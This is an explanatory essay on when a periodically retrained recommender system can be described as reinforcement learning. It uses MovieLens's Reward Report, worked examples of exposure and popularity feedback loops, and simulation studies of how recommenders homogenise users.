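# When a periodically retrained recommender counts as a reinforcement-learning system

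## Preference models, ranking policies and reinforcement learning

A recommender system selects items, such as films, songs or news stories, for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Most recommenders use machine learning. Engineers fit a statistical model to records of what users did, and the software uses the model to decide what to show next. Supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples so that it can make predictions. Reinforcement learning instead produces a rule for choosing actions, which an algorithm improves by trying actions and measuring the reward they bring.

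Many recommenders fall between the two. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, says that deployed systems often combine supervised models, which engineers update now and then, with hand-designed rules that turn predictions into decisions. The service acts on the predictions, users respond, and engineers refit the model on the responses. Although it nominally only predicts, over several rounds such a system acts, collects results and adapts, roughly as a reinforcement-learning system does. Whether it counts as one depends on how strictly the term is defined, and the white paper itself treats reinforcement learning both as a technique and as a metaphor for automated decision-making.

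The following example and all its figures are invented. A film service has 500 films and a few thousand users, including Ana. Its home page shows three films at a time, and users rate what they watch from one to five stars.

### From predictions to a ranking

Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* defines the supervised problem as learning from example pairs (x, y) to predict y for new values of x. For the film service, x describes a user and a film (the user's past ratings, the film's genre and cast) and y is the number of stars. The problem assumes that the inputs come from a fixed probability distribution D(x). The aim is to find a function h with the lowest expected loss, Σ D(x) L(y, h(x)), where L measures the size of an error and is usually the squared difference when y is a number. The algorithm can't compute that sum directly, so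 it minimises the average loss on the training examples. The resulting h is the service's preference model.

To choose which films to show Ana, the service needs a ranking policy, a rule that turns the preference model's predictions into an ordered list. The obvious policy scores every film Ana has not seen, sorts the films by score and shows the top three. Another policy could use the same predictions but keep the third slot for something unfamiliar. The choice of what to rank by can matter a good deal. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that content models have vastly different effects depending on whether a platform promotes posts with many predicted "likes" or posts with long predicted comments.

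A model can also predict ratings more accurately than another and rank films worse. Suppose Ana would on average give three films 4.5, 4.4 and 3.0 stars. A model that predicts 3.5, 3.4 and 2.0 is one star too low on each film, for a mean squared error of 1, but it ranks them correctly. A model that predicts 4.3, 4.5 and 3.0 has a mean squared error of about 0.02 but puts the wrong film first. Barto and Dietterich note more generally that a poor approximation of the reward can be very useful for finding the best option, provided the approximation is highest for that option. So once the service uses its predictions to choose films, the prediction loss no longer fully measures how well the service is doing.

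### The reinforcement-learning problem

In a reinforcement-learning problem, an agent acts and an environment responds over a series of time steps. The standard formal version is the Markov decision process.

| Term | Meaning | In the film service |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the environment that bears on what happens next | Ana's tastes and mood, what she has seen, whether she still subscribes |
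| Observation | The part of the state that the agent can measure | Her recorded ratings, clicks and searches |
| Action | What the agent chooses at each step | The three films on her home page |
| Reward | A single number that follows the action | Minutes she watches that evening |
| Transition | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action | How tonight's page affects the Ana who logs in tomorrow |
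| Policy | The rule that leads from observations to actions | The ranking policy |

A state is "Markov" if, given that state and the action taken, earlier history adds nothing to a forecast of the next state. Whether this condition holds depends more on how the state is described than on Ana herself. A log of her star ratings will rarely meet it, since she may be tired of heist films even though she gave every one of them four stars. A common workaround is to treat the last several observations together as the state.

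The agent's goal is a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward is worth now. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count in the choice of an action. A system with a horizon of one step is myopic: it takes only r₀ into account, which is also what happens when γ is 0.

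Suppose the service must choose between a thriller and the first part of a trilogy for Ana's top slot. The thriller brings 100 minutes of viewing tonight and 20 on each of the next two evenings, because she has nothing to come back for. The trilogy brings 60 minutes on each of the three evenings. With a horizon of one step, the thriller is ahead by 100 minutes to 60. With two undiscounted steps, the films tie at 120, and with three, the trilogy is ahead by 180 to 140. Raising the discount factor γ also favours the trilogy, which comes out ahead over the three evenings once γ exceeds about 0.62. All these calculations assume the same behaviour from Ana and differ only in how they count future viewing.

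If actions earn rewards but do not change the next state, the problem is a contextual bandit. At each step the agent sees a context (here, Ana's profile), picks an action and collects a reward, and the action does not influence the next context. If this were a bandit problem, Ana would log in tomorrow in the same condition whatever she saw tonight. The second and third evenings would bring the same minutes after either film, so the thriller would be the right choice at every value of γ. An agent in a bandit problem therefore loses no reward by ignoring later states when it picks an action.

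A bandit problem is still harder than a supervised one, because the service sees Ana's reaction only to the films it shows. It has to explore, which means sometimes showing her a film she may not like to learn how she reacts. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues describe a hypothetical video app that always plays recent videos on the topic a user most often watches to the end. The user may get bored, and the app never discovers topics that she would like but has not yet seen. Exploration addresses the second problem but not the first, because the app's own choices cause the boredom. A bandit algorithm can respond to boredom once it shows up in the context, but when it chooses tonight's video, it cannot consider whether that choice will bore her later. For the same reason, Gilbert and colleagues note, such algorithms cannot plan to manipulate the user over longer periods. Their choices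 still have later effects on users, but the algorithms do not take those effects into account.

Which of the two models better fits a real service is a difficult empirical question. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, a paper from the streaming company Spotify, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) write that nearly all recommenders use algorithms trained on short-term metrics, even though most users return repeatedly. They grant that a myopic strategy could still be nearly optimal, since people may be best off with whatever they are most likely to play at that moment. But momentary choices may instead reflect impulse, in which case a different criterion would help listeners form more satisfying habits. They consider both possibilities plausible until someone builds and tests a recommender that uses such a criterion.

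### Two timescales of adaptation

The film service adapts to Ana at two speeds. Its preference model h has parameters θ, the numbers set by training. Ana's rating history is part of the input x, so when she gives a musical five stars on Tuesday, her predictions change at once and her next page has more musicals on it. The parameters θ stay the same until Sunday, when the engineers retrain the model on the week's ratings. Retraining changes θ, so the predictions can change for every user, including people who have not opened the site for a month.

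Gilbert and colleagues would call Tuesday's change control feedback, in which a fixed rule maps new observations to new actions, and Sunday's change behaviour feedback, in which data alter the rule. A thermostat has only control feedback. It reacts to the temperature many times a minute but never learns, which is why engineers call it automatic control and not reinforcement learning. A page that changes as soon as a user rates a film is therefore not evidence of learning, and the case for describing the recommender as reinforcement learning has to rest mostly on Sunday's change.

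The Sunday retraining also allows a second definition of the agent. In the version above, an action is a page of films and the reward is minutes watched. In the white paper's appendix on repeated retraining, the state is the distribution of the user population, the action is the choice of θ, the policy is the rule for updating θ, and the reward depends on the model's loss on the post-deployment population. Both descriptions fit the film service, but a step lasts an evening in the first and a week in the second. Anyone who calls the service myopic needs to say which step they mean.

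### Problem and method

"Reinforcement learning" refers to both a kind of problem and a kind of algorithm, and much of the disagreement over recommenders comes from confusing the two. A service faces a reinforcement-learning problem, in the full sense used here, when its actions affect future states and rewards. It uses a reinforcement-learning method when its algorithm optimises over those effects, for instance by estimating how much Ana will watch over the coming weeks if she starts the trilogy tonight.

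A service can face a reinforcement-learning problem without using a reinforcement-learning method. If Ana's tastes, patience or subscription depend on what she sees, the film service has such a problem, even though it uses only a supervised model and a sort. Similarly, chess is a sequential game even for a beginner who always takes the most valuable piece on offer. Engineers could also run a long-horizon algorithm on a service where nothing carries over from one evening to the next, but they would gain nothing by it.

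The reinforcement-learning label can also be applied more loosely. Barto and Dietterich observe that anyone can convert a supervised task into a reinforcement-learning task by turning small losses into large rewards, although they see no clear reason to do so, since the result is a harder problem. The reverse conversion generally does not work. Similarly, Gilbert and colleagues describe supervised learning as the special case in which accuracy is the reward and the horizon is one step. By that standard, a program that reads handwritten letters is also a reinforcement-learning system. Describing the film service in this notation therefore tells us almost nothing about it. In particular, it doesn't show whether the service's actions change what comes next, which depends on the service and its users.

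### What can change between one training round and the next

Supervised learning assumes a fixed data distribution, but the distribution will change in a service that runs for years. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of change, known in the machine-learning literature as covariate shift and concept shift. For recommenders, "composition shift" and "preference shift" are more descriptive names.

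Composition shift is a change in who uses the service, and so in the model's input distribution P(x). *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) gives an example in which many people with a strong interest in violent films join a platform. Because recommenders tend to favour whatever is popular, the algorithm starts to recommend such films more often to existing users, including Ana, whose taste has not changed.

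Retraining can produce a similar result without any bias towards popular items. Suppose the service can fit only one of two models. Model A is off by half a star on comedies and by two stars on violent films; model B is off by one star on comedies and by half a star on violent films. While comedies make up 90% of the ratings, A has the lower mean squared error (0.625 against 0.925). Once the newcomers bring the split to 50–50, B has the lower error (0.625 against 2.125). The next retraining therefore selects B, and Ana, who watches only comedies, gets worse predictions than before.

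Preference shift is a change in what a given user wants or clicks. P(y|x) changes, so the same person responds differently to the same item. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* gives the example of exposure to a fake news story. Studies have found that such exposure raises people's belief that the story is accurate, and it presumably also raises their later interest in such stories. The effect on future clicks is an inference, since the studies measured belief.

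Neither definition specifies what causes the change. The fans of violent films may have come because of a magazine article, or because the service had gradually been ranking such films higher and word spread. Ana may warm to documentaries because a friend likes them, or because the home page has offered her one every night. The training data could look the same whichever cause was responsible. But an action of the service has altered a later state only if its rankings caused the change, and a retrained model will adapt in either case without distinguishing between them.

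This is why real systems are harder to classify than they look. Gilbert and colleagues call MovieLens, a long-running film recommender, a "static preference model", yet they still interpret it as a reinforcement-learning system. Other researchers have proposed formal tests for whether a system counts as an agent at all. Which features of a retrained recommender justify describing it as reinforcement learning, and what can an engineer or auditor predict from that description that they could not predict from "a supervised model, refitted every week"?

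## MovieLens, a film recommender documented as a reinforcement-learning system

MovieLens is a website that recommends films to people who rate films on it. GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, released it in August 1997, after an earlier film recommender called EachMovie shut down. The site predicts ratings by supervised learning and ranks films mostly by those predictions. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and colleagues nevertheless use it as one of four worked examples, alongside a Meta chatbot, a game-playing program and a traffic controller. They say that because the site is old and its operators have retrained it repeatedly, one can interpret it as a reinforcement-learning system learning a ranking policy in a changing environment. Their detailed document about the site contains most of the information needed to check that interpretation.

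### What a Reward Report contains

A Reward Report describes what an automated system optimises, why its designers chose that, and what happened after release. It has six sections: basic details, the intent of the optimisation, the institutions and people involved, the technical implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. Designers should revisit the report on a schedule. The maintenance section ends with a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from earlier kinds of documentation.

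Those earlier kinds include model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why writing a new model card after every update would not be enough. First, the effects of a deployed system change over time, and a series of updates can undo earlier efforts to limit harm. Second, a model card leaves out why the designers chose a learning algorithm and what evidence would change their minds. Third, people often use a model through an interface that stays the same while engineers replace the model behind it.

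Three of the template's questions matter a good deal for a retrained recommender: how often the engineers retrain each component, and why that often; whether the data could have a sampling bias; and which changes in the environment the optimisation takes into account, and which it leaves out as drift.

### Action, objective and adaptation

The argument for using reinforcement-learning vocabulary on a supervised model is that, once someone uses the model for a purpose and refits it, it acquires the action, objective and adaptation that a reinforcement-learning agent has by design. People usually act on a model's predictions. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, a Californian town where drivers jammed suburban streets by following a short cut that routing apps had predicted. The action also serves an objective, so the same traffic model will produce different routes depending on whether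 the app minimises travel time or fuel. Engineers often update the model with data they collected while it was in use, which makes the system adaptive.

MovieLens easily meets this criterion, since it shows pages of films, orders them by a formula and refits its models on new ratings, but so do many other systems. A weather service that issues flood warnings and refits its model every month also has an action, an objective and adaptation, even though its warnings don't affect the rain. If refitting on new data is enough to count as adaptation, the criterion can't distinguish a reinforcement-learning problem from ordinary forecasting.

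Gilbert and colleagues seem to mean something stronger, because they also speak of the dependence between past decisions, observed data and current models. One of their examples is software that predicts crime. It sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, and the patrols make further arrests there, so the decisions of one round influence the data of the next and the bias in the data grows. Whether MovieLens resembles the crime software or the weather service depends on how its pages affect the ratings it later trains on.

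### The site and its changelog

By March 2015, when its changelog ends, MovieLens had about 250,000 users and 30,000 films, and 20 to 30 people were signing up each day. The site shows an ordered list of films, ten to a page, which users can page through or filter by year, genre and other search terms. The system observes those search terms and a log of ratings, each with a user, a film, a number of stars and a time. GroupLens trained the first version on about 2.8 million EachMovie ratings of 1,600 films by 72,000 users, and has since discarded those ratings.

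The changelog has thirteen entries. Some record a dataset release or a new discussion forum, but others record changes to three features of the recommender itself.

| Period | Recommender model | Rating scale | What a new user does first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to February 2003 | User-user collaborative filtering (from version 1.0, in 1999) | Whole stars | Rates 5 films, from pages with nine random titles and one well-known title |
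| February 2003 to November 2014 | Item-item collaborative filtering | Half stars | Rates 15 films, from pages of popular titles that leave out the top 50 to 150 |
| From November 2014 | Each user chooses a model | Half stars | Gives preferences among groups of films |

A user-user model predicts Ana's rating of a film from the ratings of people whose past ratings resemble hers. An item-item model predicts it from her ratings of similar films, where two films are similar if the same people tend to like both. Since 2014 users have been able to choose the item-item model, a matrix factorisation model, a model for newcomers or a baseline without personalisation. The matrix factorisation model learns a short list of numbers for each user and each film and combines them to predict ratings.

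GroupLens introduced half-star ratings because they were the most requested feature in a user survey. It raised the sign-up requirement to 15 ratings because the item-item model needed that many. Meeting this requirement took new users 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% never finished. The site now builds a provisional rating profile for each newcomer by combining their preferences among groups of films with other users' ratings.

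The sign-up page also influenced the training data, although Gilbert and colleagues do not draw the connection. In the early version, nine out of ten titles were random. This served as a form of exploration, because chance, not the model, decided which films newcomers could rate. From 2003, newcomers saw popular films instead. At 20 to 30 sign-ups a day and 15 ratings each, the page would have gathered 300 to 450 ratings a day if everyone had finished, all for films that already had many ratings.

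None of the changelog's entries records a retraining. Gilbert and colleagues base their interpretation on repeated retraining, so its frequency is important, but elsewhere in the document they note only that GroupLens updates the models' parameters "less frequently" than users enter ratings. The changelog also omits a change to the ranking formula in version 4.0, which is described instead in the section on performance metrics.

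### The ranking formula

Before version 4.0, the ranking depended only on predicted ratings. MovieLens now scores film i for user u as

0.9 × rank(r̂ᵤᵢ) + 0.1 × rank(pᵢ)

where r̂ᵤᵢ is the rating that the preference model predicts and pᵢ is the number of ratings that the film received from all users in the past 10 days. The function "rank" converts both quantities to a scale from 0, for the lowest value in the whole catalogue, to 1, for the highest.

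Suppose Ana filters the list for westerns from the 1970s and two films remain. Film A has a predicted-rating rank of 0.95 and a popularity rank of 0.20. Film B's ranks are 0.90 and 0.80.

Film A: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875

Film B: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.89

Ana sees B first, although the model predicts that she would prefer A. In general, a lead in popularity rank makes up for a deficit one ninth as large in predicted-rating rank. If the function spaces the 30,000 films evenly, the largest possible popularity lead makes up for about 3,300 places, so the most-rated film of the past ten days can finish ahead of an unpopular one that the model ranks thousands of places higher.

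Judging from the formula, the popularity term probably also creates a small feedback loop. If Ana and other users see B near the top of their pages, some of them will rate it, and its rating count over the past ten days will rise. If its popularity rank goes from 0.80 to 0.90, its score rises to 0.90 and its lead over A grows from 0.015 to 0.025. If A had instead been in front long enough to reach a popularity rank above 0.35, with B still at 0.80, A would have stayed first. So the order of the two films can depend on which had a head start, even if nobody's opinion of either has changed. The ten-day window limits the effect, since a film loses its advantage soon after people stop rating it.

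This loop needs no retraining, because the formula uses the latest count directly. It also connects users, because when the site shows B to Ana and she rates it, B moves up slightly on other users' pages. A description that treats each user as a separate environment would leave out this connection.

Gilbert and colleagues call the weighted sum the reward, but it fits the usual meaning of that word poorly. MovieLens can calculate the sum before it shows a page, and a policy that sorts films by the sum will always obtain the highest value available, even if the user then hates all ten films. "Scoring rule" would be a more accurate name. The stars that users later give are much closer to a reward, but the system uses them as labels to train its models. People at GroupLens also considered user satisfaction when they chose the formula, in a slower outer loop around the software. They kept the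 popularity term because of evidence that users were more satisfied with it.

MovieLens predicts ratings and sorts films by them. Saying that it "maximises reward" could mislead readers into thinking that the site searches for whatever makes people give high ratings.

### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues classify feedback by where the information goes. MovieLens has both control feedback and behaviour feedback, as does the film service with its Tuesday page and Sunday retraining. The popularity loop is also control feedback, because a fixed formula responds to new counts.

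Exogenous feedback occurs when the system's surroundings change in response to it, in ways that its designers left out of the specification. In a 2022 workshop version of the paper, Gilbert and colleagues give the example of creators who turn to outrage and conspiracy theories because recommenders send traffic to whatever grabs attention. Another example is a smart thermostat, which may change what people consider a comfortable home. Gilbert and colleagues consider the concept richer than distribution shift, the usual term in supervised learning, because it also covers the interactions that caused the shift. An agent that could predict such effects could in principle plan around them, but they doubt that this is possible in practice because it would take extremely rich observations and an extremely long horizon.

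Gilbert and colleagues treat exogenous feedback through film studios as out of scope, because MovieLens is small and has little to do with the commercial film business. This seems right, since producers are unlikely to change a film to rank higher on the site. The site's datasets are a more plausible channel. GroupLens released collections of ratings in 1998, 2003, 2009 and 2015, and researchers elsewhere use them. If the site's pages influenced which films people rated, that influence is now in the data of other recommenders too. The MovieLens specification doesn't cover those systems.

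Other outside events affected the site but were not feedback. Netflix ended the service from which MovieLens had taken its posters and plot summaries, so GroupLens had to find another source. That changed the environment, but nothing suggests that MovieLens caused it. An auditor who calls a change "exogenous feedback" has to show that the system contributed to it.

### Retraining as a sequential problem

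Gilbert and colleagues make the fuller argument in the appendix to their white paper, where they compare several kinds of learning problem. In each, a system makes decisions repeatedly and learns from data as it goes, but the problems differ in what those decisions can influence.

| Setting | What the system chooses | Do its choices affect which data it gets? | Do they affect the population itself? |
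|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | A prediction for each item that arrives | No | No |
| Active learning | Which items to ask about | Yes | No |
| Contextual bandit | An action that brings a reward | Yes | No |
| Performative prediction | The parameters of a model | Yes | Yes |

In performative prediction, a population responds to the deployed model. Repeated retraining is a simple strategy for this setting. Each round, the developer deploys a model, observes the new data distribution, and chooses the parameters with the lowest loss on it for the next deployment. In the white paper's example, a celebrity's face in a thumbnail is at first a good predictor of clicks. Once a recommender relies on it, people who make poor videos add celebrity faces to their thumbnails, and the correlation weakens. The next model therefore has to work on data that the previous one helped to change. This version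 of the problem assumes that the population responds fully within one step, so a long horizon matters less than it would if the effects built up slowly.

Two of the white paper's warnings about this setting apply to MovieLens. One is that a retrained model does well if people behave predictably, which may conflict with what a service is for. For instance, a film site could reduce its prediction error by collecting most of its ratings on films that nearly everybody likes, but it would learn little about anyone's less common tastes.

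The white paper also points out that a population's response depends on how a service turns predictions into decisions, so the same model can produce different data if the decision rule changes. GroupLens changed its rule when it added the popularity term in version 4.0. Even with an identical preference model, people would then have been shown different films and would probably have given different ratings. Anyone comparing ratings from before and after the update to see whether tastes had changed would have to account for the new rule, as well as the new sign-up procedure and rating interface in the same version.

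Gilbert and colleagues describe MovieLens as "repeated retraining", which the white paper discusses under performative prediction, in the bottom row of the table. But their evidence fits the middle rows better. They accept that the site influences which ratings it receives but doubt that it changes its users. MovieLens would fit the bottom row if "population" meant the set of recorded ratings, which does depend on the deployed model, but then we couldn't infer from a change in the distribution whether any person had changed.

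### An exposure loop without a preference loop

In the MovieLens document, Gilbert and colleagues name three sources of change in the environment: new films appear, users come and go, and users' preferences shift. The ranking policy has a horizon of one step and accounts for none of these. They consider this appropriate because the site does not aim to shift broad patterns of film consumption. They also think outside factors are more likely than MovieLens to explain the changes, and they add that its data are too coarse to detect feedback of this kind.

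The main difficulty is that the ratings log records when a user entered a rating, not when the user watched the film. Users don't always rate a film just after watching it, and some enter ratings in batches for films they saw long before. Suppose a heist film appears on Ana's page on Monday and she gives it four stars on Tuesday. The log does not show whether she watched it on Monday night because of the page or saw it at a cinema ten years ago.

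It is reasonable to doubt that MovieLens creates a preference loop, in which recommendations change users' tastes and the changed tastes then enter the training data. People watch films in many places and hear about them from friends, critics and advertisements, so a university website with 250,000 accounts is probably a minor influence on most of its users. But the data are too coarse to show whether such a loop exists, and the site's purpose is not evidence of its effects.

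The claim about outside factors is weaker for who uses the site. Gilbert and colleagues attribute most of the growth since 1999 to word of mouth and unsolicited press. Word of mouth is at least partly a response to the service, because people who get good recommendations are more likely to tell friends about it. The sign-up page also affected who used the site, since one newcomer in eight gave up before finishing it. MovieLens therefore helped change its own user base, but the sign-up page's effect is no evidence that the ranking policy changed anything, because researchers designed that page.

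Gilbert and colleagues concede that the ratings dataset is probably biased, because users rate only films that appear on a page and that they have watched, and the system influences both, directly or indirectly. They think users' ability to search for films the site would not have shown them reduces this bias but is unlikely to remove it. This is an exposure loop, in which what the system shows determines what data exist for the next training round, even if no user changes. It distorts the data in ways that engineers can partly correct.

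Batch rating makes a preference loop harder to detect, because the ratings have no clear connection with recent viewing, but it makes an exposure loop easier to sustain. A user who saw a film years ago can rate it as soon as the title appears on a page, so the site can influence its next training set without getting anyone to watch a film.

The site may also influence how many stars people give. It shows its predicted rating next to each film, and Gilbert and colleagues mention anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, as a possible source of bias. They note that broad trends in the ratings did not change when GroupLens removed a legend explaining what the stars meant. That is some evidence about the effect of the legend, but not about the effect of the predictions, which stayed on the page. The same update combined the predicted stars with the graphic that users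 click to enter a rating, which could well have made anchoring stronger. If Ana would have given a film three stars but gives it three and a half after seeing a prediction of four, the model's recorded error is half a star instead of a full one, and the next model trains on the higher rating.

How far an exposure loop supports the reinforcement-learning description depends on what counts as the environment. The site's actions clearly change what the ratings log later contains, but the document gives no evidence that they change people or their tastes. It seems better to count only people and their tastes as the environment, because a bandit algorithm's choices also change its log, so if the log counted, no problem would be a bandit problem. On the document's evidence, MovieLens is close to a contextual bandit that does little deliberate exploration. It may be something more, but nobody could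 check that from its log. In either case, it does not use a full reinforcement-learning method, because its ranking policy ignores all later effects.

### What the description adds for accountability

The reinforcement-learning vocabulary may be useful even if MovieLens is a borderline case. A typical model card for MovieLens could report only each model's accuracy on a fixed dataset. There would be no particular reason to include the weight on popularity, the one-step horizon, the sign-up page or the site's influence on its own data. The Reward Report includes all of these because its template has questions about them, and an engineer who rejects the label could still answer those questions.

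Gilbert and colleagues write in their white paper that when a system does not account for the effects of its decisions on the environment, its Reward Report should justify the omission and include a monitoring plan proportionate to the stakes. The MovieLens document justifies the omission and gives a rough plan: the researchers will revisit the design if the oversight metrics change greatly or if many users complain on the site's forum. These metrics are the numbers of users, films and ratings, the monthly active users and the logins per user. All of them could stay steady while ratings became concentrated on a few hundred films. The share of new ratings that go to the most-displayed films would be a better warning sign. To calculate it, GroupLens would need a record of which films each page contained, but the ratings log in the document has no field for that.

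The MovieLens report also does not show how a Reward Report affects the people who run a system, because Gilbert and colleagues compiled it from a history of MovieLens published in 2015. Their hypothetical traffic example comes closer to the intended use. In it, a controller steers self-driving cars to prevent jams at a motorway exit in California. Transport officials notice that it slows diesel vehicles down. They record this in the changelog before anyone knows that it matters, and add diesel traffic to the metrics they monitor. Ten weeks later, residents of a nearby city complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. The earlier entry helps the officials find that the controller has been driving these vehicles away from the exit, and they set up a task force.

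A report can also usefully record unanswered questions. In the report on BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot, Gilbert and colleagues note that the company planned to retrain the model on user feedback but, as of January 2023, had not disclosed how often. An auditor of a commercial recommender would also want to know how often it is retrained.

The white paper is mainly meant to support outside scrutiny, and it proposes Reward Reports for trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society organisations. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a company's strategic use of machine learning can amount to "human-driven RL" even when engineers make some of the decisions that an algorithm would make in a fully automated system. On this view, a company could not avoid questions about its objectives by pointing out that its model only makes predictions. The stakes are much lower for MovieLens, whose operators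 publish the details of their models and answer users' questions about them on the forum.

Gilbert and colleagues expect Reward Reports to be most useful for data-driven systems whose actions have clear and automatic results. MovieLens fits only part of that description. It orders its pages automatically, but people mostly act on its recommendations elsewhere, and the site receives data about what they did late or never. A streaming service can record which films it showed, which ones each user started and how long they watched. It could therefore test for effects that the MovieLens log is too coarse to reveal, and it would have less reason to leave that part of its report blank.

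## Simulated recommenders that retrain on their own logs

When ratings on MovieLens changed, researchers could not tell from the log whether users' tastes had changed or users had only seen different films. In a simulation, they can rule out a change of taste by fixing every user's preferences in advance. Any changes in the training data then come from the items on offer, the ranking and chance.

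### How a ranking selects its own training data

Even if Ana's tastes never change, the film service influences its data at every step between one retraining and the next. It first selects three of the 500 films for her home page, so the other 497 cannot get a click there that evening.

People also click more on items near the top of a list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, model this by multiplying a user's own valuation of an item by n^−0.8, where n is the item's position. An item in second place therefore counts for 57% of what it would in first place, and an item in tenth place for 16%.

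The resulting log has gaps. If the service trains on clicks instead of star ratings, a film that Ana was shown and ignored looks the same as one she was never shown, because neither has a click. A model that treats them alike will underestimate her interest in films she hasn't been shown. On Sunday the engineers refit the model, the service sorts by the new predictions, and last week's films are the most likely to appear again. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how biases accumulate over such rounds. Popular items become more dominant, and users the system serves badly generate less data, so their recommendations get worse.

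### A false lead between two articles

Suppose a news site has two articles, A and B, and readers click on each in 10% of its views. The site splits the first 1,000 views evenly. By chance, A gets 55 clicks and B gets 45. A gap at least this large would occur in about three out of ten such trials. The site then gives the leader 80% of the next 1,000 views.

| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
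| Views, round 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Clicks, round 1 | 55 | 45 |
| Views, round 2 | 800 | 200 |
| Expected clicks, round 2 | 80 | 20 |
| Total clicks | 135 | 65 |
| Share of all clicks | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Round 2 clicks ÷ share of round 2 views | 100 | 100 |

A model fitted to the raw counts now gives A 67.5% of all clicks, although readers like the articles equally. This is a small case of popularity bias, in which a system favours popular items more than users' tastes justify. If the site keeps the 80–20 split, A's expected share reaches 77.5% after ten rounds and continues to approach 80%, so in the long run the model reproduces the site's own allocation of views.

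A less extreme policy would give each article views in proportion to its past clicks. Article A would then get 55% of the views in round two and, on average, 55% of the clicks, so its false lead would tend neither to grow nor to shrink.

Dividing each article's second-round clicks by its share of views gives 100 for both, the number of clicks expected if either article had received all 1,000 views. The same division turns the first round's clicks into 110 and 90, so A still leads by 210 to 190 over both rounds. The correction removes the part of A's lead that came from exposure, but the rest came from chance, and only more data will reduce it.

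### Do users become more alike?

Chaney and colleagues studied this loop with 100 simulated users and a catalogue that grew by ten items at every time step. Each item has a fixed value for each user. At each step, every user chooses one item they haven't chosen before, based on its position and the part of its value they already know, which averages 98%.

The researchers compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one by how well their attributes matched the user's profile (content filtering), one by matrix factorisation and one by the choices of the user's social contacts. The other two, included for comparison, used a random order and an "ideal" order based on each user's true values. Each recommender ran under two training schedules. With single training, it gathered data from randomly ordered new items for 50 steps, trained once, and ran for another 50. With repeated training,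 it gathered data for ten steps and then retrained at each of the remaining 90. The researchers also mention runs of 1,000 steps, but both schedules total 100. All results are averages over ten simulated worlds.

To measure homogenisation, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the recommender represented as most similar. They calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. If Ana and Ben have each chosen 50 items, ten of them in common, the index is 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway, so the researchers subtracted the same pair's index under the ideal recommender.

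When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to that level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made similar users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the difference grew as the cycles continued. Randomly paired users also became more alike, most under the popularity ranking and least under content filtering. The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

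The single-training systems learned from 50 steps of randomly ordered data, while the repeated-training systems started with only ten. Some of the difference between the two conditions may therefore come from the poorer starting data rather than from retraining.

The finding on utility, the value that users get from the items they choose, is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Homogenisation increased without a corresponding gain in utility, and the users whose utility fell furthest below what the ideal recommender would give them were generally the most homogenised. This is a correlation across users, and a model that represents someone's unusual tastes badly may both lower that person's utility and lead them to the same choices as other people.

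Homogenisation also differs from concentration, in which a few items account for most of the consumption. Matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised users about equally, but matrix factorisation led to more unequal consumption across items.

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran 400 trials for each recommender in each condition. They again found much more homogenisation with repeated training. The description was ambiguous in places, for example about whether a new item stayed in users' lists after its first appearance, so they tried many versions and kept the one whose results were closest to the original. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had fixed every detail beforehand. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that varied designs and poorly documented methods limit what researchers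 can conclude from recommender simulations.

Newer simulations start from records of real behaviour. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) fitted eight recommenders to purchases on Amazon (1,021 users and 1,448 items after filtering) and to listening histories on the music site Last.fm (366 users and 9,254 artists). It then simulated two years of daily choices with monthly retraining. The adoption rate, set between 0 and 1 for each run, was the probability that a user would choose from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing unaided.

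The Amazon results broadly agree with the earlier ones. With SpectralCF, the recommender that concentrated demand most, the Gini coefficient of purchases across items rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. (At 0, all items sell equally, and near 1, a few take nearly all the sales.) The average overlap between users more than doubled. In one comparison, purchases of coffee, the best-selling item, were 36% higher at a SpectralCF adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower.

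On Last.fm, where listening histories overlap much less, the average overlap rose by at most about 15%, and it fell slightly under a recommender that suggests items similar to a user's past choices. The top tracks gained almost no new listeners, and most of their extra plays came from people who already listened to them. How much a retrained recommender homogenises its users therefore seems to depend heavily on the algorithm and the catalogue.

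In the 2026 paper's simulations, each user's consumption becomes more concentrated over time within any one run. This revises the same group's earlier finding, in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), that the loop makes each individual's purchases more diverse. At the end of the simulation, users with higher adoption rates still generally have more even consumption than those with lower rates, especially on Last.fm.

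The narrowing was similar at every adoption rate, so much of it probably comes from the rule for unaided choices rather than from the recommender. Under that rule, 40% of the options are the items the user has chosen most often and another 40% are general bestsellers. The researchers also refit the rule as the simulated history grows. The users therefore have a feedback loop of their own, and their tastes are not strictly fixed, so this is a less direct test of the exposure loop than the 2017 simulation.

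### Weighting clicks by exposure

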